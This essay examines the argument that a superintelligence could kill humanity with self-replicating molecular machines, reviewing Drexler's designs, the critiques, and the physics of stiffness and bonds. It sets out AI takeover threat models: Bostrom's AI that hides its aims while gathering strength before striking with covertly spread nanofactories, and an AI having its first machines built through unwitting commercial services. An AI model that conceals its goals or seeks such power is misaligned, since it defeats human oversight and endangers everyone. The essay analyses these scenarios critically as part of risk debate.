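# Molecular nanotechnology as a lower bound on how a superintelligence could kill humans

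## What molecular nanotechnology is and how it entered the debate on AI

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building machines and materials by placing molecules where a design calls for them. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s. Nobody has built the machines he described, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone could. The idea matters to the debate on AI because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that a superintelligence could kill everyone with engineered machines about a micron across. A superintelligence is an AI that is much faster than all of humanity and far better at planning, science and engineering. They add that this is a lower bound on what it could do, a claim Yudkowsky made bluntly in 2022.

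### Sizes, bonds and replicators

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a micron is a thousand nanometres. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the physicist Richard Feynman counted 32 atoms of an ordinary metal across 8 nanometres. An atom is therefore about a quarter of a nanometre wide, and some 4,000 of them fit across a micron. Proteins, the large molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells, contain hundreds to thousands of atoms or more. Insulin has about 800 and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 10,000, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many bacteria are about a micron across, and a human red blood cell is about seven. Even a cube of diamond that small, one micron on a side, contains more than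 170 billion atoms.

Bonds between atoms vary widely in strength. In a covalent bond two atoms share electrons, and separating two carbon atoms joined this way takes about half an attojoule (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Weak bonds include hydrogen bonds and van der Waals attractions. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker than covalent bonds, and possibly hundreds of times weaker or more. Covalent bonds run along a protein's chain, but mostly weak bonds hold the folded chain in shape. These break and re-form easily at body temperature, which lets a protein flex, grip another molecule and let it go again. In diamond, by contrast, every carbon atom has covalent bonds to four neighbours, which is why diamond is so stiff.

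Cells build proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines of more than 100,000 atoms each. A ribosome reads messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, three chemical letters at a time, and adds the matching amino acid to a growing chain. There are about twenty kinds of amino acid. The chain then folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Some proteins are recognizably machines. ATP synthase has a rotor driven by a flow of protons, and kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Others are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, including reactions that make things other than proteins. Plants use enzymes to make lignin, the tough polymer in wood.

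A cell is also a replicator, a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it. Some algae double their numbers in less than a day on sunlight and simple nutrients. If nothing runs out, a population that starts at *N*₀ and has a doubling time *T* reaches *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*. Thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion, which would take a month at one doubling a day. In practice, food, light, heat or other organisms stop the growth long before the population covers the planet.

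### What Drexler proposed

A chemist usually makes a new substance by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide. The chemist controls the temperature and the solvent, but not which molecules meet or where. Drexler wanted to control that too. In mechanosynthesis, a very small arm or conveyor carries a reactive fragment to a chosen spot on a workpiece and presses it into place, so that a chemical bond forms only there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks, and mechanosynthesis to placing the bricks by hand. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because LEGO bricks don't cling to the fingers. Feynman had already pointed out that very small parts stick together by van der Waals attraction, so strongly that a nut would be hard to get off its bolt.

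The favoured building material is diamondoid, which in this debate means any stiff, densely bonded, diamond-like material. Chemists use the word for a narrower family of hydrocarbons. Stiffness matters because heat keeps every molecule shaking, and a floppy arm would miss a target one atom wide.

Enough of these devices together would form a nanofactory, a proposed system of molecular machines that builds products, including more nanofactories. Drexler described one to the American charity evaluator GiveWell, whose June 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, describes a programmable machine of desktop size or larger. It would take in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, and assemble objects from data files, much as a 3D printer does. Drexler later called this version of the idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

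Molecular nanotechnology differs from the nanotechnology that companies now sell. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme, defines its field as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition covers coatings, fine particles and carbon nanotubes, none of which is a step-by-step molecular factory. The Initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, yet GiveWell found no focused research effort aimed at Drexler's goal and no scientific consensus on whether it is feasible even in principle.

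In 1986, Drexler described "assemblers", tiny mobile devices that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. He later proposed doing this work inside a nanofactory, and GiveWell reports that he considers the evidence for this stronger than for the earlier scheme. But the swarm in the argument about AI, micron-sized machines that feed and copy themselves in the open air, looks much more like the 1986 proposal. A nanofactory might be able to build such a swarm, though accepting that the factory is possible doesn't commit someone to accepting that the swarm is. Writers on both sides tend to move between the two claims without distinguishing them.

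### From Feynman's lecture to grey goo

Accounts of molecular nanotechnology usually start with a talk that Feynman gave to the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959. He asked why nobody could write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and calculated that each printed dot, shrunk 25,000 times, would still cover about 1,000 atoms. He then imagined mechanical hands building hands a quarter of their size, which would build still smaller ones, eventually producing a billion tiny lathes that together used less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Finally, he considered arranging atoms one by one, leaving out chemically unstable arrangements, and could see nothing in the laws of physics against it. He said explicitly that he was describing what those laws allow, not how to do it. Drexler's defenders have since argued in much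 the same way from what physics allows, and his critics have answered that this is a long way from showing that something can be built.

Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000, one for a tiny electric motor and one for a page of text at the pinhead scale. He paid the first in less than a year and the second only in 1985, according to The New Atlantis. The talk had little visible influence for a long time. The journalist Adam Keiper argued that Feynman never used the word "nanotechnology" and that scientific papers hardly mentioned his talk before the 1980s, in an essay summarised in Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010).

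Drexler published his first paper on molecular nanotechnology in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them as tools to build other molecular machinery, and use that machinery to build better tools. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a general audience, and the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave calculations for gears, bearings, manipulator arms and whole manufacturing systems. The chemist Richard Smalley later attacked the proposal in a public exchange with Drexler.

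Worry about runaway replicators is older than any of these books. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it through decades of fiction and quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson foresaw self-reproducing machines that could build cities or, if used unwisely, lead quickly to ecological disaster. The version that lasted is from *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

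In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much wider public. His essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics as technologies whose products might copy themselves, and called for people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. That same month, Robert Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to quantify the problem in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators consuming the biosphere. He explained that carbon-based machines would put living things in particular at risk because living things are about 23 percent carbon by weight, compared with 0.03 percent for rock in the Earth's crust, and contain chemical energy, which ordinary rock mostly lacks. He thought such machines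 were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. Drexler told GiveWell much the same.

Safety rules for well-meaning engineers are of limited use if accidents are not the main danger. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, nonetheless helped to write some in 1999 and 2000. The leading development principle was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 2003 a bill in the US House of Representatives called for a study of safe nanotechnology that would cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

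### From nanotechnology to AI

Philosophers of catastrophe were by then treating nanotechnology and AI as neighbours. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named nanotech systems and machine intelligence together as sources of unprecedented danger and opportunity. In July 2008, at a conference in Oxford, he and Anders Sandberg handed out an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported:

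| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for the highest extinction figure of any single cause, 5 percent, which was ten times the figure for a nanotechnology accident. People still cite the 5 percent, but it is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected cognitive biases to have affected the rest. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. The survey is fairly good evidence that this community, in 2008, took the weapons seriously and had mostly stopped worrying about accidents.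 It also listed weapons and AI as though they were separate problems.

Yudkowsky (2008) connected molecular nanotechnology to AI in a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argued against the view that intelligence is a bookish talent and no match for a gun, since humans began without impressive claws or armour and invented guns. He thought a very fast mind would first want "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world at a speed closer to that of its own thoughts. Molecular nanotechnology suited this purpose because its basic operations are fast and it can copy itself from atoms, which are a ready supply of identical, precise parts. He imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person acquiring this technology in about a week, which for the mind would amount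 to more than 19,000 years of thought, though he did not present this timetable as a forecast. Unlike the grey goo story, in which people make replicators and lose control of them, this scenario has people make only the AI, which then develops the nanotechnology itself.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky explained why an AI with nothing against people would still kill them: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He later restated this for the economist Bryan Caplan as a matter of opportunity cost, in a list of premises that Caplan (2016) published with his replies; Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice. Read literally, the remark about atoms is the weakest part of the case, since Freitas's inventory shows roughly nine thousand times as much carbon in carbonate rock as in the whole biosphere. The broader point is harder to dismiss, because nearly any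 ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials. An AI that covered the land with machinery, took the sunlight or overheated the planet would kill people as a side effect, the way builders kill ants. People might also try to switch it off, or build a second AI with different goals, which gives it a reason to remove them early. Sparing them might take very few resources, but an AI that puts no value at all on human life has no reason to give up even those. The argument therefore depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people, since one that cared about them even slightly might well spare them.

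Bostrom brought both strands to a wide readership in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). In his takeover scenario, an AI hides its aims while it gathers strength and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. In one version, it secretly spreads nanofactories around the world and then has them all produce weapons at the same moment. In another, it does not attack, and humanity dies out because the AI's construction projects destroy human habitat. Bostrom did not claim to know which plan a superintelligence would choose, but he thought we could rule out any plan that present-day humans can already see would fail.

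## The argument that molecular machines set a lower bound

Unlike Bostrom, Yudkowsky named a particular plan, though only as a lower bound. It appears in point 2 of "AGI Ruin" (June 2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He first claims, without mentioning nanotechnology, that a sufficiently capable mind with even a modest channel to the outside world would not find it hard to build up overwhelming power independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is molecular machines, which he picked because other people had already worked out in some detail what physics should allow.

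### The premises

The steps are spread over "AGI Ruin", the online supplement to the 2025 book, and comments that Yudkowsky left in December 2023 under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a critique by a physicist who writes as titotal. Put in order, they are:

1. Physics allows machines about a micron across that are much stronger than living cells and pack in more energy for their size.
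2. A superintelligence could work out how to design them.
3. It could get the first ones made through existing commercial services and people who did not know what they were helping to build.
4. The machines could then multiply on sunlight and common elements, without human factories or supply chains.
5. People could not resist them.
6. A superintelligence therefore has at least this way to kill everyone, and whatever it actually did would work at least as well.

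Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on the physics. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they treat living cells as proof that molecular machines can exist, and argue that a designer free of evolution's limits could do much better. They give less support for the claim that a superintelligence could design such machines. They think inventing them is mostly a matter of thinking, which a superintelligence could do at least 10,000 times faster than people. Their best guess is that it would need some physical testing, but not a great deal.

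AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures with high accuracy, has weakened one old objection to the design step. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold 2. The program's success is a fair reply to anyone who thought the calculation hopeless, but it is weaker evidence that thought can replace experiment, because AlphaFold 2 learned from many thousands of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

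Yudkowsky and Soares's example of multiplication is algae, many strains of which double in ten to twenty hours. They also cite Drexler's calculations for artificial replicators that would double every hour, a rate they consider conservative because some organisms are faster. A one-micron cube of diamond weighs about 3.5 trillionths of a gram, and 58 doublings would turn one machine of that weight into about a tonne of machines. This would take less than two and a half days at one doubling an hour, and between three and a half and seven weeks at the speed of ordinary algae. Both figures assume that the machines never run short of what they need. Carbon dioxide makes up only a small part of the air, so machines that built themselves from its carbon would have to process a lot of air.

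In the argument, the machines would multiply both to serve as a weapon and to replace human industry. Without that replacement, an AI that killed the people who keep its computers running would soon stop running too.

The claim that people could not resist has the weakest support. Yudkowsky argues that designed machines could kill where bacteria fail because they could tear through cell membranes and white blood cells, which are made of weaker material. The supplement compares this to a lawnmower cutting grass. If the machines work as he describes, this is a reason to think one would destroy a cell. But people also have microscopes, filters and air forces, and a machine's hardness has little bearing on whether they would notice in time that the machines were multiplying. The argument works only if the attack is over before anyone can respond, which is why Yudkowsky usually adds that everyone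 would die at nearly the same moment.

Two participants in the discussion under titotal's earlier article, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), gave odds that help show which steps people disagree about. One commenter thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that physics allows a general-purpose diamondoid factory that can copy itself, and 95 percent if the builders could use any material. titotal put the chance for the diamondoid version between 0 and 10 percent, but was more than 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible. titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

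Diamond aside, titotal and the commenter largely agree on the physics, but they disagree about whether anyone could develop a very powerful nanofactory from existing technology. The commenter guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that one would appear, and only about a 5 percent chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal doubted that even a million superintelligences could invent one in a year with the resources available on Earth. The commenter admitted to making up the 50 percent figure, and titotal also described these answers as personal guesses, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing where the two disagree.

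### What physics permits and what a planner would find

In mathematics, a lower bound is a value that some quantity cannot fall below. Yudkowsky uses the term for two different claims. The first is that physics permits machines at least this good. The second is that a superintelligence, as a better planner, will come up with something at least this effective. Readers who accept the first claim may feel committed to the second, but the second needs a separate argument.

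A little notation helps here. Let *F* be all the plans that the laws of physics permit, and let *R* be the smaller set that a particular mind could find and carry out from where it starts, in the time it has. Let *V*(*p*) be the chance that plan *p* succeeds, and let *n* be the plan that uses molecular machines. If *n* belongs to *R*, then

max *V*(*p*) over all *p* in *R* ≥ *V*(*n*)

since the best member of a set is at least as good as any other member. Nobody disputes the inequality. The dispute is over whether *n* belongs to *R*, and a proof that it belongs to *F* would not settle that. The size of *V*(*n*) matters as well. If the plan had a 10 percent chance of working, it would still set a lower bound, but the bound would be 10 percent, which is a long way from certain death. The mind must also be able to recognise its best plan, which is hard when nobody has tried any of them.

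Drexler's *Nanosystems* is evidence about *F*. Drexler tried to choose designs he could analyse with confidence, even where he expected better ones to exist. His computers, for instance, consist of sliding diamond rods, because in 1992 rods were easier to analyse than electronics on that scale. Four years later, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a different design and calculated, under less cautious assumptions, that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. If the rods would work, they set a lower bound on what molecular computers can do, and the later design suggests that the true limit is far higher. This is a sensible way to reason about technology that nobody can build yet, but it doesn't explain how to build the rods.

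Feynman reasoned similarly in his 1959 lecture. He estimated that all the books in the world came to about a million billion bits, which at 100 atoms per bit would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this estimate was safe because DNA uses only about fifty atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is several times wider than Feynman's cube and holds one fifty-seventh as much. They count this as a success for his method, which is fair given that he was writing in the age of vacuum tubes. But after more than sixty years, engineers have still not reached his lower bound on what physics allows. The supplement concedes that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed.

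An estimate of what physics allows can be a less reliable lower bound than it looks. Freitas calculated that micron-sized machines living on sunlight and air could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why that figure is neither a clear upper bound nor a clear lower one. Freitas assumed that each machine would consist mostly of radiation shielding, because Drexler had assumed, to be cautious, that a single radiation strike would disable it. That assumption is cautious when judging whether one machine would work, but a cautious estimate of the danger from a whole population would assume less shielding. They suggest that the true limit might be three hours or thirty days, and almost surely isn't three years. Their openness about this is to their credit, and it is a reason to be a little wary when someone calls a chain of such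 estimates conservative.

The commenter who gave odds to titotal also proposed a thought experiment that separates *F* from *R*. The commenter supposed that physics permits a powerful nanofactory and asked whether a galactic empire of superintelligences could build one in a million years. Both the commenter and titotal thought it almost certainly could. The commenter then shrank the empire to a solar system, then a planet, then a million superintelligences with a few years to work, and asked at each stage whether the resources would still be enough. The commenter thought the galaxy and the Earth differed only in degree, and that a million superintelligences might well succeed because they could do so much more research than humanity has done. titotal thought the galaxy was a misleading comparison, because a research programme on Earth would have limited computing power and few laboratories,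 and somebody would have to build the equipment for mass experimentation before the experiments could start.

I think titotal is right that the argument depends on justifying the step from a galaxy's resources down to Earth's. But the commenter is right that we can learn little from past human failures about exactly when resources become insufficient. Human researchers have covered a small part of the range between no effort and a galaxy's worth, and a superintelligence would start somewhere beyond them.

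### Losing at chess without knowing the moves

When people find the example far-fetched, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they don't need to be right about the details. They often explain this with chess. A club player can predict that she will lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, even though she can't predict its moves. If she could predict them, she would play as well as it does.

The rating system that chess players use makes this precise. If a player's opponent is rated *d* points higher, her expected score (with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half) is

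*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A gap of 400 points gives her about 9 percent, and a gap of 800 points about 1 percent. The formula forecasts the result from the difference in skill alone, with no term for the opening, the pieces or anything else that happens in the game.

Now suppose that halfway through the game, our club player notices a line of play by which Stockfish could force checkmate in ten moves. This gives her a lower bound on how well Stockfish will do. If it plays something else, it has probably found something better. If she then finds a flaw in her line, she loses the bound but has no particular reason to think she will win. Molecular machines are supposed to be a line of this kind, a way for a superintelligence to kill humans that humans, the weaker player, can already see.

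The chess comparison explains why a critic can't refute the forecast just by finding fault with one scenario, but it is weaker as evidence for the forecast itself. Chess ratings are based on many games, whereas there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces, and a club player will beat Stockfish if enough of Stockfish's pieces are removed at the start. An AI that starts with an internet connection and no factories may or may not be at that kind of disadvantage, and we can't tell which from its skill alone. The example of molecular machines is meant to show that the AI would have enough resources to win, because a mind that started with almost nothing could use the machines to acquire everything else.

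Another difference is how easily a line can be checked. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, and the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, so it will probably find a short forced win if one exists. In chess, therefore, a strong player can often find close to the best play the rules permit. But an engineer who wants to know whether a new molecular tool will stick to its workpiece may have to build it to find out. titotal similarly points out that a Go program can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a laboratory cannot run experiments at that rate.

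The chess analogy understates the weaker side's disadvantage, because both chess players know all the legal moves. In a contest over technology, the weaker side doesn't know all the possible moves, just as a scientist in 1850 could not have listed the inventions of the following century. People could lose to a method that nobody alive has thought of, even if every method they know of is difficult.

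### From diamondoid to algae

Yudkowsky has been telling this story for a long time, in changing words. In a version from about 2014, a superintelligence looks for the fastest way to gain power in the physical world and doesn't bother to earn money. It works out how proteins fold, uses proteins to build simple tools, and goes through several generations of tools until it has diamondoid machinery. Yudkowsky stopped there, on the grounds that it wouldn't need anything more advanced. The passage describes how a mind could stop depending on the human economy, and nobody dies in it.

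People sympathetic to his general view were already uneasy about the example. In an undated forum discussion, *For FAI* (FAI means "friendly AI"), participants debated whether molecular nanotechnology was the best way to present the danger. One complained that things Drexler had promised in the 1980s had not arrived. Another replied that life is itself a form of self-assembling molecular nanotechnology, so physics must allow programmable systems of that general kind. Both the complaint and the reply have recurred in discussions of the argument since then.

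The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is more recent. titotal found no uses of it in Google Scholar and traced its first appearance online to a tweet of 15 September 2021. Almost every other use was by Yudkowsky or someone quoting him. The phrase then appeared in "AGI Ruin", where many people first encountered it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed it among the things that had made the whole subject feel unreal to him, and Émile Torres, a critic of the effective altruism movement, called it "patently ridiculous" and a reason to dismiss the risk from AI.

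titotal's complaint was more practical. The phrase sounds like an established scientific term, so a reader may look it up, find no research under that name, and conclude that Yudkowsky is making things up. This is a reasonable criticism of the phrase, and a weak one of the idea, since Drexler, Freitas and Merkle had all written at length about diamondoid machinery before Yudkowsky gave it a catchy name. A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also objected that diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the research programme that titotal went on to examine, was narrower than what the term was meant to cover.

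Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic that nobody knows how to assemble a diamond lattice mechanically. titotal thought the new phrase was worse. Ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from them, and it gives readers nothing to search for. Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about the weakest links in a structure, which fail first. He did agree to stop contrasting human technology with a biology that "sticks to ionic bonds" and static cling, because lignin is a counterexample.

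Algae had become more prominent in the argument. In a tweet, Yudkowsky described them as tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves and run on "general assemblers", by which he meant ribosomes. He thought a superintelligence should not find it very hard to repurpose ribosomes to build tougher things. In a criticism of the tweet, titotal objected that ribosomes make only proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful in the 2025 supplement, where they call ribosomes universal only for the building blocks of life.

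In every version of the claim, a superintelligence starts with proteins and ends with very small machines that do not need people, but the later wording is less specific about the material. A diamond lattice is a definite proposal that chemists can dispute, while "covalently bonded" covers an enormous range of structures, most of which nobody has studied. This makes the claim more likely to be true, and also harder to test. The change was not necessarily made in bad faith, because the argument never needed diamond in particular. However, Drexler's calculations are for stiff, densely bonded machines, and someone who gives up that material can't simply assume that his performance figures still apply.

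Algae almost fully support the premise that a self-copying factory can multiply without human industry. But because algae are cells, they don't prove that such a factory can also be much tougher than a cell. The machines in the scenario have both properties, so algae don't show that those machines already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares still need the argument from chemistry and Drexler's designs to support the premise about toughness.

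### The part machines play in the book's story

In his 2022 list "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky described molecular machines as a weapon, but he also used the ability to build them as a rough mark of when an AI becomes dangerous. He imagined an obedient AI using them to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, so that nobody could build a hostile one. He added that he didn't advocate this and meant it to indicate how much power it would take to stop everyone from building a hostile AI.

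Yudkowsky and Soares say that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part II of the book tells an extended story of an AI takeover, and according to the supplement, they deliberately wrote it without assuming that the AI has any general ability to build things with atomic precision, whether through ribosomes or mechanosynthesis. They moved their analysis of nanotechnology from the printed book to the web because they think a superintelligence would not need an overwhelming technological advantage to win, although it would probably have one.

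According to the supplement, an AI with Drexler's technology and a lead of only a few months could destroy all its competitors, human or artificial, and whatever a superintelligence actually did would be at least that decisive. In the story chosen as an example, however, the AI wins without molecular machines. This is compatible with the supplement's claim, since an AI that can win without the machines could presumably also win with them. But the story isn't evidence for the lower bound, because it doesn't address whether the machines would work. It also doesn't show by itself that people would die as quickly or as surely as they do in "AGI Ruin".

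In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares still expect advanced technology to decide the contest. The supplement's page for chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, lists the questions the printed chapter takes up, including whether the idea relies on impossible science-fiction technology and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage. But they no longer ask the reader to accept one particular technology first. A commenter under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* had urged something similar in 2023, arguing that the central example should not depend on taking a side in another fierce dispute about what engineers will be able to build.

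## The physical case that machines could outdo living cells

Nobody can yet test the machines Drexler described, so the claim that physics allows something better than a cell rests on calculation. Most of the calculations about machinery are Drexler's. Yudkowsky added a simpler argument for why diamond is so much stronger than flesh, and an explanation of why evolution would have missed stronger designs.

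### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, which means designing things that nobody can make yet to find out what a later technology could do. The blog post *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes his definition of the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law".

Drexler's standard precedent is the rocket. In a passage that appears in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that nobody in the early twentieth century had the metalworking or engineering skill to build a large space vehicle, but physicists already understood rocket propulsion. That was enough for Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, to show that a rocket could leave the Earth, though not to predict when one would.

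Drexler keeps to well-understood physics, leaves wide margins for error, and claims only that machines at least as good as the ones he describes are possible. His book *Nanosystems* has a chapter on uncertainty about the position of parts and an appendix on method, which covers the difference between upper and lower bounds.

Stiff, covalently bonded parts suit this approach. Drexler explains in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* that a simulation of a stiff part gives much the same answer even if its estimates of the forces are slightly wrong. A stiff part also can't fold up, so nobody has to calculate the delicate balance of energies that determines a protein's shape. But he adds that such parts will be among the hardest to synthesise. He thinks that with today's technology, researchers have to choose between devices that laboratories could aim to build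 and devices that theorists can model reliably. This is why the route he proposed in 1981 starts with designed proteins. The trade-off is awkward for the argument about AI, because the designs that can be modelled most reliably tend to be the furthest from anything a laboratory can make.

The comparison with rockets makes the method look a little better than it is. Tsiolkovsky could extrapolate from fireworks and military rockets that already flew, whereas Drexler's nearest equivalent is the ribosome, which works in water, has soft parts and forms one kind of bond. He grants that these conditions are very different from those in his factory.

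A safety margin also protects only against problems the designer has thought of. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006. It identified no specific flaws in them, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. But it concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. That seems fair, because the calculations are careful but nobody has been able to check them against a working machine.

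### An arm of four million atoms

A central design in *Nanosystems* is a robot arm about 100 nanometres long and a third as wide. Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that a drive shaft 1.5 nanometres across would turn a gear, which slowly screws a telescoping section in or out, while two pairs of angled joints swing the tip. The shafts turn about 700 times for each rotation of a tube segment, so the arm can lengthen in steps of about a thousandth of a nanometre. Tools and materials reach the tip through a hollow channel. The arm contains about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Freitas and Merkle counted 49 parts and allowed about 10 million atoms for an arm with its supports.

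Small machines work quickly because their parts have less far to travel. At a tip speed of one centimetre a second, which Freitas considers conservative, a metre-long arm would take 100 seconds to move its tip a distance equal to its own length. The 100-nanometre arm would take ten millionths of a second, and with shorter movements it could perform about a million operations a second. If each operation added one atom, the arm would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.

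A whole factory would be much slower than that. *Nanosystems* lists capabilities, quoted by Open Philanthropy, that include making a one-kilogram product in under 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours) and a production system that can double its own capital stock in the same time. Freitas and Merkle describe a version with ten stages of progressively larger machines, which would make a one-kilogram object in about an hour. The speed at which the later stages assemble the largest parts limits the output of the whole system. Drexler also sketched a much simpler device that would carry out about 200 operations a second and, as Freitas and Merkle report, take about a day to build something as complex as itself.

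These figures are for machines that work on sorted ingredients in a controlled interior, and they don't carry over directly to a micron-sized machine operating in the open. A cubic micron has room for about 7,000 arms with their supports. Freitas estimates that one arm uses 0.1 picowatts when moving without a load, so 7,000 would use about 0.7 nanowatts. Full sunlight delivers only about 1 nanowatt to a square micron. A machine powered by sunlight would have to run far fewer arms or run them more slowly, and it would still need room and power for its other parts.

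Some of Drexler's size estimates, however, now look too large. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar manipulator that needed only 2,596 atoms.

### Heat and the stiffness of tools

An arm that builds by position has to hold still enough, despite the heat that shakes it, to hit one atom and miss its neighbour. Freitas and Merkle compare the difficulty to that of someone with Parkinson's disease repairing a wristwatch. If the arm behaves like a simple spring, its typical jitter in any one direction is

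Δ*x* = √(*kT* / *s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *kT* is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A stiffness of 20 newtons per metre means that a force of one nanonewton pushes the tip aside by 0.05 nanometres. The useful comparison is with the distance between two bonded carbon atoms in diamond, 0.154 nanometres.

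| Stiffness | Jitter at 300 K | Jitter as a share of the carbon bond length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 9% |
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 42% |
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 132% |

Drexler says that careful design can usually keep the stiffness above 20 newtons per metre, and Freitas gives 25 for the arm in *Nanosystems*. Jitter is inversely proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a tool 200 times softer jitters about 14 times as much, which is enough to make it miss. Cooling reduces jitter, but the softest tool in the table would have to be at 1.5 K, close to absolute zero, to be as steady as the stiffest one at room temperature.

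Rare large errors matter more to a factory than the typical jitter. Drexler allows the tip to stray by about 0.15 nanometres. Moving it that far takes an energy of ½*sx*², or about 54 times *kT* at a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre. If the jitter follows a bell curve, the stiff tip would be that far out in fewer than one in 10²⁴ checks, compared with nearly half for the softest. Drexler's own estimate of the error rate due to heat is higher, at about one in 10¹⁵ operations, or one error in roughly thirty years at a million operations a second. Impurities and unwanted reactions would cause further errors.

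Unlike a very soft arm, a stiff one can therefore pick out a single atom by position alone. An enzyme is much softer than diamond, but it can still do exact work because it closes around the molecules it works on. Its precision depends on how steadily it holds them against each other, not on how much the whole enzyme wobbles. The calculation is a good reason to make a positioning arm stiff, but it doesn't show that precise chemistry needs an arm.

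### Why flesh is weaker than diamond

Engineers already build things from silicon, ceramics and other strong materials, but the features they make are far larger than an atom. Cells build very complex structures, but from weaker materials. The Foresight Institute describes Drexler's work as a study of what would happen if someone combined the two approaches by building complex structures full of strong covalent bonds.

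Yudkowsky begins his case for expecting a large improvement by comparing flesh to steel beams joined with Scotch tape, which will come apart at the tape however strong the steel is. Strong and weak bonds are easiest to compare as multiples of the thermal energy *kT*, which is about 0.004 attojoules at body temperature. Breaking a carbon bond takes about half an attojoule, or nearly 120 times *kT*, while breaking a typical hydrogen bond takes about 10 kilojoules per mole, or only about four times *kT*.

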